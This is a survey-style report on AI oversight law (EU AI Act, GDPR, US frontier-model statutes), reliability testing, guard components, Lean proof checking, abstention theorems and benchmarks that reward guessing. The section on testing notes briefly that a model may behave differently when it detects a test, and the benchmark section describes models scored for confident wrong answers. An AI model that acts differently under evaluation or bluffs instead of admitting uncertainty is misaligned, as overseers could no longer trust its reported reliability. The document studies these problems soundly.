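Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply when a radiologist reads the scan and signs the diagnosis. Data protection authorities do not accept token involvement, such as a quick click on "approve". The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. Review by a caseworker who almost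 always follows a score may therefore not count as human involvement either.

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR when planning oversight. GDPR case law is useful here because courts examine how much influence the person overseeing a decision has on the outcome.

### American laws on frontier models

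Three US states have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

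The Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, which publishing the framework does not prove.

These laws govern how developers manage rare, very large harms, and none of them requires a person to check a model's individual decisions. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A missed bleed or a wrong voting deadline is far below that level. In the United States, the CT tool would instead come under the rules for medical devices.

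The closest European equivalent is a set of duties in the AI Act for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They must notify the European Commission of such models and assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and most of the developers concerned have signed a code of practice on how to meet them. The EU therefore regulates both the model and its high-risk uses, while the three state laws regulate only the model's developer.

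### Can anyone test whether oversight is "effective"?

Article 14 does not define "effectively", and lawyers can read it in two ways. On a narrow reading, the provider complies if the overseer has the right information and controls. An inspector could confirm this at a desk by pressing the stop button, checking that the override works and finding the passage on automation bias in the training material. Green's objection to human oversight policies applies fully to this reading, because a provider could supply all of this and radiologists could still miss the tool's errors.

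A more demanding reading starts from the article's stated aim that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that reading, the provider should show that people who use the tool catch its mistakes. It could do so with the test suggested earlier for effective oversight, planting, say, 20 wrong outputs among 200 scans.

The text permits this test but does not require it. A provider could also reasonably object to a requirement that held it responsible for the result everywhere. Radiologists who catch 18 of the 20 errors in a quiet test room might catch 10 at the end of a night shift, and the provider does not control the hospital's staffing levels. A fair division of responsibility would have the provider test the design before sale and the hospital repeat the test under its own working conditions.

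The choice between these readings matters a lot for the clause on automation bias. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of the bias. Awareness is easy to document, but experiments are needed to show whether it makes people less likely to follow a wrong output. The standards could settle much of the dispute by specifying a test, or leave it open by asking only for documents.

### Who answers when oversight fails?

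The Act requires the provider to make oversight possible and the deployer to appoint and support the people who carry it out. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty on the individual radiologist. The radiologist can still face a negligence claim under national law after a missed bleed, and the formal record may count against someone whom the hospital named as the overseer. Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that responsibility for new risks must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology, and not pass to workers.

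In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is, and this is largely right. The law specifies which organisation must appoint the overseer, but not how senior that person should be or how much time they need. McClune describes companies that dismissed experienced staff and then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Such a contractor may have the competence the Act requires but lack the authority to stop the software. McClune also complains that nobody says how anyone will enforce the requirement. This goes too far, since a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

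Writing for IAPP, an adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act reports repeatedly finding organisations that regard their Article 26 duties as "the vendor's job". This mistaken view is convenient for a hospital with no staff to spare, but a provider in another country cannot train the hospital's night staff or notice that nobody is reading the alerts.

The division is less clear for general-purpose reasoning models. If the hospital turned an ordinary chatbot into a diagnostic tool, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties in Articles 13 to 15 as well. It would need to know how the chatbot fails, and the original developer is best placed to explain that. The Omnibus specifies that the original provider must inform the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider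 has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and a hospital that went ahead anyway would be responsible for a system it did not build and could not fully examine.

### Does the Act ask too much or too little?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and makes excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo considers the Omnibus a missed chance to fix this, because its changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU more time. That description is accurate for the duties in Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26, which the Omnibus postponed without changing their wording.

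It is harder to establish whether the Act's requirements are excessive. Phrases such as "appropriate", "as resilient as possible" and "appropriate and proportionate" make them flexible, and no provider has to reach a particular error rate. But this flexibility can also raise costs, because a small company that cannot tell how much testing is enough may pay consultants for far more than it needs, or stay out of the market. The complaints that the Act costs too much and that it protects people too little could therefore both be right, since vague duties can cause both problems.

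The case that the EU weakened the Act is strongest for machinery. The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards or common specifications, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council say the change avoids overlapping rules while keeping a consistent level of protection.

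Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can tell from the forklift's records whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law, and that nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry over the AI Act's safeguards.

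The two-year gap they fear would not be unique to machinery, because the high-risk duties for medical devices and other products also start only in August 2028. The uncertainty about what the machinery rules will contain is a stronger objection. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that these rules should reflect, including Articles 13 to 15 but not Article 26. The forklift's manufacturer would have to make it possible to oversee the braking system, but the warehouse's duty to appoint a trained person with the authority to take the truck out of service would have to come from elsewhere, such as the general law on safety at work.

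## How can reliability be defined, tested and kept within limits?

The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, so providers and buyers have to decide what a system must get right and under which conditions. Makers of self-driving cars start by listing the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which a car may drive itself, and call this list the operational design domain. An operating domain for any other AI system likewise lists the conditions in which the system may operate.

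A reliability claim is easier to support when it covers a narrow domain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a car that drives itself only on motorways and in traffic jams, where driving is easier than on city streets. But the car must stop driving itself when it leaves that domain, so it also needs a dependable way to detect the end of the motorway or the start of heavy snow. If it detects these only nine times in ten, it will sometimes keep driving itself in conditions the claim doesn't cover.

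This problem is easier for the CT tool. A scan's file normally records the patient's age and the scanner model, so a few lines of ordinary software can reject a child's scan or one from an unlisted machine. A scan blurred by the patient's movement is harder to catch, because somebody has to decide how much blur is too much.

### A domain for a model that takes any question

SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, raises the question of how anyone could write precise requirements for complex, open-ended tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby find the same difficulty in identifying hazards. An engineer can foresee most of what might go wrong with a single-purpose system by studying its purpose and setting, but for a general-purpose model would have to consider every use in every setting.

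As with the hospital's report-drafting model, the practical solution is to define a domain for one use. An election office could permit a chatbot to answer questions about registration deadlines and polling places in one state, in English and Spanish, for one election. Limiting the use also removes some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a medical advice system does not need its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its developer can block such requests.

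The office still has to recognise which messages fall within the domain. A voter might ask for the address of a polling place and, in the same message, whether an old conviction in another state affects their eligibility. A filter that sorts messages will also make mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 messages lie outside the domain and the filter stops 90% of those 50, the chatbot answers five questions of a kind it was never tested on, and a sound test of the service has to include them.

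### What it costs to test a claim

Once the domain is settled, a tester can draw cases from it and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a tester who sees *n* straight successes can reject *p* as the failure rate, because a system that unreliable would rarely do so well. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

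| Failure rate to support, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting 1% would then take about 470 trials.

A detector's miss rate can be tested only on cases where the condition is present. To support a miss rate below 1%, the CT tool has to flag 300 bleeds in a row. If one scan in ten shows bleeding, the test needs about 3,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses. If one bleed in ten is a thin one along the skull and the hospital wants the same assurance about those, it would need about 30,000 scans.

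Testing for the most dangerous failures would take impossibly long. Bloomfield and Rushby put the limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner at about one in a billion flight hours. Testing to that level would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. To support a rate of one per billion, a company would have to drive three billion miles without a fatal accident, by the rule of three. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need more than 11 years.

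Aircraft makers avoid this by examining the design as well as testing the product. Without evidence from the design, *n* hours free of failure give only about even odds of another *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a system contains no faults, the same *n* hours make another 10*n* likely. The maker can begin with a few aircraft and use their flying hours to support the claim for a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this method doesn't work for systems based on machine learning, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to justify the initial confidence. Nearly all the evidence then has to come from tests.

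The arithmetic also depends on the choice of test cases. They must resemble real use, in the same proportions, and someone must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical AI benchmarks do not meet these standards. Correct answers to 1,000 exam questions are little evidence of how a model will answer the 1,000 questions that voters type. Test results are also weaker evidence if the model has since been updated, or if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

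These difficulties do not seriously hinder modest claims about reliability. Where a program can mark the answers, 3,000 trials may cost very little, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically sound testing could be enough for uses that pose no immediate danger to life.

### When a task has many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task.

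| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish a 100-step task nine times in ten, an agent can make only about one error in 950 steps. By the rule of three, supporting that rate requires around 2,850 correct steps in a row, which is nearly as much work as running 30 whole tasks without a failure. Testing whole tasks is better because it does not rely on the errors being independent.

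Errors at different steps of a task are often not independent. Imagine an agent that gets every step wrong in one task out of 100, perhaps because it misread the instructions, and makes no errors in the other 99. It succeeds at 99% of steps and 99% of tasks. An agent with the same success rate per step but independent errors would fail almost two in three tasks of 100 steps. A deployer who knew only the success rate per step could not tell the two agents apart.

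An agent can also correct its mistakes, as o4-mini did when it simulated its first plan for the River Crossing puzzle and found the fault. If an agent with 99% success per step finds and fixes 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 ends in a lasting error, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. This works only for errors that the agent can detect and that allow a second attempt. Even then, an agent that pages the wrong surgeon loses time before it pages the right one.

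### Answering only some of the cases

Without improving the model, a developer can lower its error rate by letting it answer only the cases in which it is most confident. Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by both the error rate on the answered cases and the coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers.

The earlier example of 1,000 decisions shows the trade-off between withholding fewer decisions and making fewer errors. The system made 20 errors, 16 of them among the 100 decisions it marked as uncertain. The last row shows a hypothetical stricter threshold, which withholds another 200 decisions and removes two more errors.

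| Coverage | Decisions answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 90% | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 2 | 0.3% |

Withholding the first 100 decisions removes most of the errors, but withholding the next 200 takes twice as much staff time and removes few more. The two remaining errors have high confidence scores, so a threshold can remove them only by withholding nearly every decision. How well selective prediction works therefore depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. How models learn to abstain is a separate problem.

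Developers also need to check the figures on cases they did not use to choose the threshold. A developer who tries 50 thresholds on one set of cases and reports the best result will overstate the system's performance. Even in a fair test, four errors in 900 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. Overall coverage can also hide unfairness, because a system that answers 90% of questions may answer nearly all of those in English and far fewer in Spanish.

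### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about the next case if the system is allowed to give more than one answer. Suppose the CT tool also has to name the kind of bleeding, each scan shows only one of the five kinds, and the hospital wants the tool's answers to include the correct kind at least 90% of the time.

1. The hospital collects 99 scans with confirmed diagnoses that the tool has never seen. For each, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the correct kind. A high score means that the tool was badly wrong.
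2. It sorts the 99 scores from low to high and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Say this is 0.85.
3. For a new scan, the tool lists every kind whose score would be at or below the cut-off, which here means every kind to which it gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the new scan resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct kind is on the list. With *n* scans and a permitted error rate of α, the position of the cut-off score is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

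The guarantee holds even for a bad tool, but a bad tool produces long lists, and a list of all five kinds amounts to abstaining. A good tool's list usually contains a single kind.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the 99. A new scanner or a change in which patients the hospital admits breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If eight bleeds in nine are large and the list includes the correct kind for 95% of them, it can include the correct kind for only half of the thin ones and still reach 90% overall. The hospital could calibrate the tool separately for thin bleeds if it has enough of them.

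A language model cannot list every possible answer to an open question, but developers can have it generate several and keep those that pass a threshold set on earlier questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) includes this method, called conformal selection, among the practical ways to make a model abstain. The method needs similar questions whose answers someone has marked, which are easier to find for registration deadlines than for legal advice.

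### Checking the output with a simpler component

Confidence scores come from the same system that makes the errors, but engineers can add a separate component, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that break a rule. If the guard is ordinary software that is simple enough to verify, it can support a strong claim about the whole system even though nobody can verify the AI inside.

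Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. AI may fly it in any way within that block. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft nears the boundary.

A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard must identify what is on the road, which usually requires AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other labels and never established where she was heading, so a guard that relied on the same classifications could not have helped.

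One alternative is a plain radar that triggers the brakes. Engineers can verify it, but it may brake hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several simple guards, each for a small part of the operating domain, such as dense traffic or the open motorway, and a verified detector that selects the right one. They also recommend a cautious second AI system that steps in early, so that the radar brake is rarely needed. Nuclear plants use similar layers. One system keeps the reactor within safe limits, and an independent system shuts it down if the first fails.

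Duplicating the AI gives less protection than it seems to, because both systems may fail on the same hard cases. If their failures were independent, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together only once in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence by testing.

Many errors by agents would be easy to guard against. Before the hospital's agent pages a surgeon, a short program can check the number against the on-call list. A database can block the deletion of anything that has no recent backup. A program can also check an election chatbot's dates against the official calendar. But no simple program can check whether a draft report describes a bleed correctly, because that requires reading the scan.

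### OpenAI's mathematics release

Mathematics is the best example of outside checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

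Mathematicians could not have refereed 722 manuscripts quickly. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that the field has a "trust bottleneck" even in ordinary times, because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, removes much of the need for trust. An author writes definitions and proofs as code, and Lean checks every step. Its creator explains in a talk (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*) that the checking relies on a small core program, the kernel, and that other programs can check an exported proof independently. The kernel is a guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, and it checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

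About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Errors are also not always independent, as this one affected all three papers.

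A Lean check guarantees only that the code proves the statement written in the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. If the mistake had made the statement too easy to prove instead of false, Lean would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem.

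Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that this code did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

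Comparing statements is usually much less work than checking a proof, and an expert can often do it in a few lines, but some comparisons are long. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

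With a proof checker such as Lean, people no longer have to follow every step of a long argument. They only have to decide whether it proves what they wanted, which is a smaller job that they can do well. Software developers can use the same approach where they can state precisely what a program should do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a loop in which a language model drafts a formal specification, a verification tool returns the errors, and the model revises the draft until it passes. But most questions can't be checked this way. For example, no formal statement captures what it means for a radiology report to be right.

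### A proof that perfect accuracy requires abstention

A developer might hope to combine these methods into a system that never gives a wrong answer and still solves everything a person can. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that this is impossible if people also assume that the system is never wrong. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *accurate* if, on every case, it either answers correctly or abstains.
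- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The proof uses the task of deciding whether a computer program is "well-behaved", which means that it eventually stops on every input. A system *A* examines a program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". The short version of the proof assumes that *A* always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Now consider this program, *G*, which runs *A* on *G* itself:

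```
program G:
    if A(G) = "well-behaved" then
        loop forever
    else
        stop
```

1. If *A* answers "well-behaved", *G* loops forever and the answer is false. An accurate *A* therefore never gives this answer.
2. After any other answer, *G* stops at once. If *A* is accurate, then, *G* is well-behaved.
3. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so an accurate *A* has to answer "don't know".
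4. People who trust *A* assume that it is accurate. By steps 1 and 2, they have proved that *G* is well-behaved, and so have solved a case that *A* can never solve. *A* does not have human-level reasoning.

Programmers can build such a program because a program can obtain a copy of its own code. The argument is based on Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems of mathematics contain true statements they cannot prove, and on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop.

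The person in step 4 has no special insight. *A* could print the same four steps as an exercise, but if it gave "well-behaved" as its answer, *G* would loop and the answer would be wrong. The person's conclusion depends on trusting *A*, because someone who doubted it could not rule out that it answers "well-behaved" by mistake. A second AI system that assumed *A* was accurate could solve the case just as easily. Retraining *A* to handle *G* doesn't remove the problem, because the retrained system has its own program that it cannot classify correctly.

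The full proof drops the assumptions that *A* always finishes and never varies its answer. *G* takes two inputs, a program *P* and a record *T* that supposedly shows *A* checking *P*. If *T* is not a valid record ending in "well-behaved", *G* stops. Otherwise, *G* runs *P* on the same two inputs and returns something different from *P*'s output. An accurate *A* labels *P* well-behaved only if *P* stops, so *G* always stops too. But if there were a valid record of *A* labelling *G* itself well-behaved, then *G*, given *G* and that record as inputs, would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. *A* can therefore never label *G* well-behaved, even by chance.

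Time limits do not remove the problem. For any number of steps *T*, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it does not stop within *T* steps, but an accurate system must itself run for almost *T* steps before it can give that answer. They extend the result to safety checks. If a checker always finishes, never takes any action on a list of harmful actions, and is accurate and trusted at deciding whether programs take those actions, there is at least one harmless program that it cannot confirm is harmless.

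### Does calibration avoid the problem?

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result even for calibrated systems, which may be wrong sometimes. In their version of calibration, the system can answer at random. If it says "halts" about a program with probability *p*, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of *p*. The system may also abstain every time.

Their program runs the system on itself many times and estimates whether *p* is above one half, with at most a 1% chance of error when *p* differs from one half. If *p* seems to be above one half, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts. So if the system says "halts" 70% of the time, the program almost never halts, and if the system says it 30% of the time, the program almost always does. At exactly one half, the program halts at most 10% of the time, which is also too far from *p*. That leaves only zero, where the program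 halts with at least 99% probability but the system can never say so. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain, although their tolerance of 0.25 would strictly also permit an occasional, wrong "does not halt".

Panigrahy and Sharan require the match on every program, which is much stricter than ordinary calibration. Calibration describes a whole group of scans, so a well-calibrated CT tool can still be badly wrong about any one of them. Similarly, a system that got Panigrahy and Sharan's program wrong could still be well calibrated over 1,000 ordinary ones.

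### The same problem in different words

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, also arrive at abstention, but they start from people's expectation that a system will give the same answer to a question however they word it. They prove that for some simple problems, a system that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. The paradox is that a specialised system can solve the same problems without error if each is given in only one fixed wording.

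One of their examples is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments in the shortest time. If the first delivers 1/10 per second and the second 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. The problem becomes difficult because the same number can be described in different ways. Suppose the first rate is 1/2 and the second is given as a computer program that prints ever closer approximations to it. After a million approximations equal to 0.5, the next might be slightly higher or lower, and no method can always tell from the code whether this will happen. If the rates are exactly equal, any split of the treatment is right, but if they differ even slightly, only one treatment is correct. A system that has to answer must eventually choose, and someone who knows its code can write a description that makes the choice wrong.

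Such a description, if written in MATLAB, need be only about 3,300 characters longer than the system's own code. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no separate checker can detect all these errors, and that even one that uses randomness cannot be right more than half the time on every input. For some problems, a system can give the correct answer even though no system can prove that the answer is correct.

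The proposed remedy is a system with a time limit. Within that limit, it returns either "I know" with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". For any problem with only one solution, it returns "I know" if the limit is long enough. When the two rates are equal, it always returns "I don't know". The system needs a limit because no program can work out in advance which questions it will never settle.

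### What the theorems leave open

Neither result describes how current products fail. Ravikumar uses the paradox to argue for better abstention, but points out that current language models are not as consistent as it assumes. Setting a confidence threshold is also not equivalent to the "I don't know" function in the theorem. Chatbots that give different wrong meanings for "PGGB" are making an ordinary error that better training or a search tool could fix.

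The definitions behind both theorems also allow no exceptions. Panigrahy and Sharan do not count a system as accurate if it gives one wrong answer in a billion, or as having human-level reasoning if it proves every famous conjecture in mathematics but abstains on *G*. They acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they do not argue that people reason better than machines.

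The difficult cases are also artificial. Panigrahy and Sharan build theirs from the system under test, whereas a head scan doesn't contain a copy of the CT tool. They suggest that such cases may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to review a program that calls the same agent. Even then, if the agent honestly answers "don't know", the only consequence is that somebody else has to review the program.

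The theorems do rule out requiring a general system to answer everything and never be wrong. A buyer must allow some errors, some abstentions or both, and can set a limit on each. For example, a hospital might accept one wrong answer in 100 and one abstention in ten on head scans of adults. Neither proof rules out a tool that meets that standard, and about 300 answered scans without an error would be enough to support the claim that it meets the error limit.

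## How can a system be made to say when it does not know?

A limit on abstentions, such as the hospital's one in ten, is useful only if the system abstains on the right cases. Language models often answer when they should abstain. Kalai and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, trace this to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, and it produces false statements even if every sentence it learns from is true. Later training could correct much of this, but developers usually judge the result by tests that give no points for "I don't know".

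### Why predicting text produces false facts

A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. Writing only true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them, and statisticians know a lot about why programs fail at recognition.

Suppose a program has to label proposed answers as valid or wrong. Half are valid answers from the training text, and half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can do this job, because it gives every possible answer a probability. It labels an answer valid if that probability is above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers. If *V* is the number of valid answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that

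share of false output ≥ 2 × share of wrong labels − *V*/*E* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off.

The factor of two comes from how each kind of labelling mistake appears in the model's output. A wrong answer above the cut-off makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the labelling test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/*E*. A valid answer below the cut-off causes errors indirectly. A calibrated model has to produce as much text below the cut-off as the real text contains. Valid answers can supply little of it, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest is false.

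A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the program cannot tell the right date from a wrong one and mislabels half of the dates it sees. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so the model gets nearly all such birthdays wrong, as would anyone who picked a day at random.

To estimate how many facts are missing in this way, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof relies on the training text containing no information about unseen birthdays, so their true dates can be treated as if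 they were drawn after training. The full theorem subtracts some small corrections, which lower the 20% to about 19% for birthdays, given a billion training examples and a perfectly calibrated model.

The theorem assumes that facts are unrelated, and it does not explain every hallucination. Consistent with the theorem, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text. But titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models have often invented titles. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks store titles less well than databases do.

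The result also applies only to pretrained models. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be a poor predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, even though accuracy will never reach 100%.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades chatbot replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. On SWE-bench, a programming test, a model scores zero whether it submits a faulty fix or admits it could not find a fix.

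Two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this affects rankings. The last column gives the score each model would get per 100 questions if each error subtracted one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini's lower score does not reflect less knowledge. When both models were told to make their best guess, with no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

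### The threshold for answering

A penalty for errors changes what a model should do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right scores, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

if it answers. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call *t*.

| Cost of an error, *L* | Answer only if confidence is above |
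|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* = 3, a guess at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. If a wrong answer lost only 1 point, the same guess would score 0.2 on average and be worth making.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the system is used. Kalai and colleagues compare an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented weight limit for a lift. An election office might decide that a wrong registration deadline does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and require the system to be at least 90% confident before it answers, since a voter who gets no answer can still telephone the office.

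The rule also needs calibrated confidence. If a model is 80% confident on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time, it will answer them at *L* = 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

Teachers have long deducted marks for wrong answers in exams. Kalai and colleagues add the "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess freely when the penalty for a wrong answer is low and hold back when it is high, and a tester can check whether it adjusts.

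### Four frontier models with stated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and gives its first answer only if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise it abstains.

| Model | Share right, no rule stated | With the agreement check | Score, stated penalty of 1 | With the agreement check |
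|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but its right answers also fell by 10 percentage points. Every model's accuracy dropped, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the prompt included a penalty, the check raised every score.

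Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped without the check. When Kalai and colleagues scored the ordinary answers with the same one-point deduction, Grok 4 got 0.02. It got 0.22 when the prompt announced the deduction. Some of the wrong answers therefore came from models that could have declined to answer but had not been told about the penalty.

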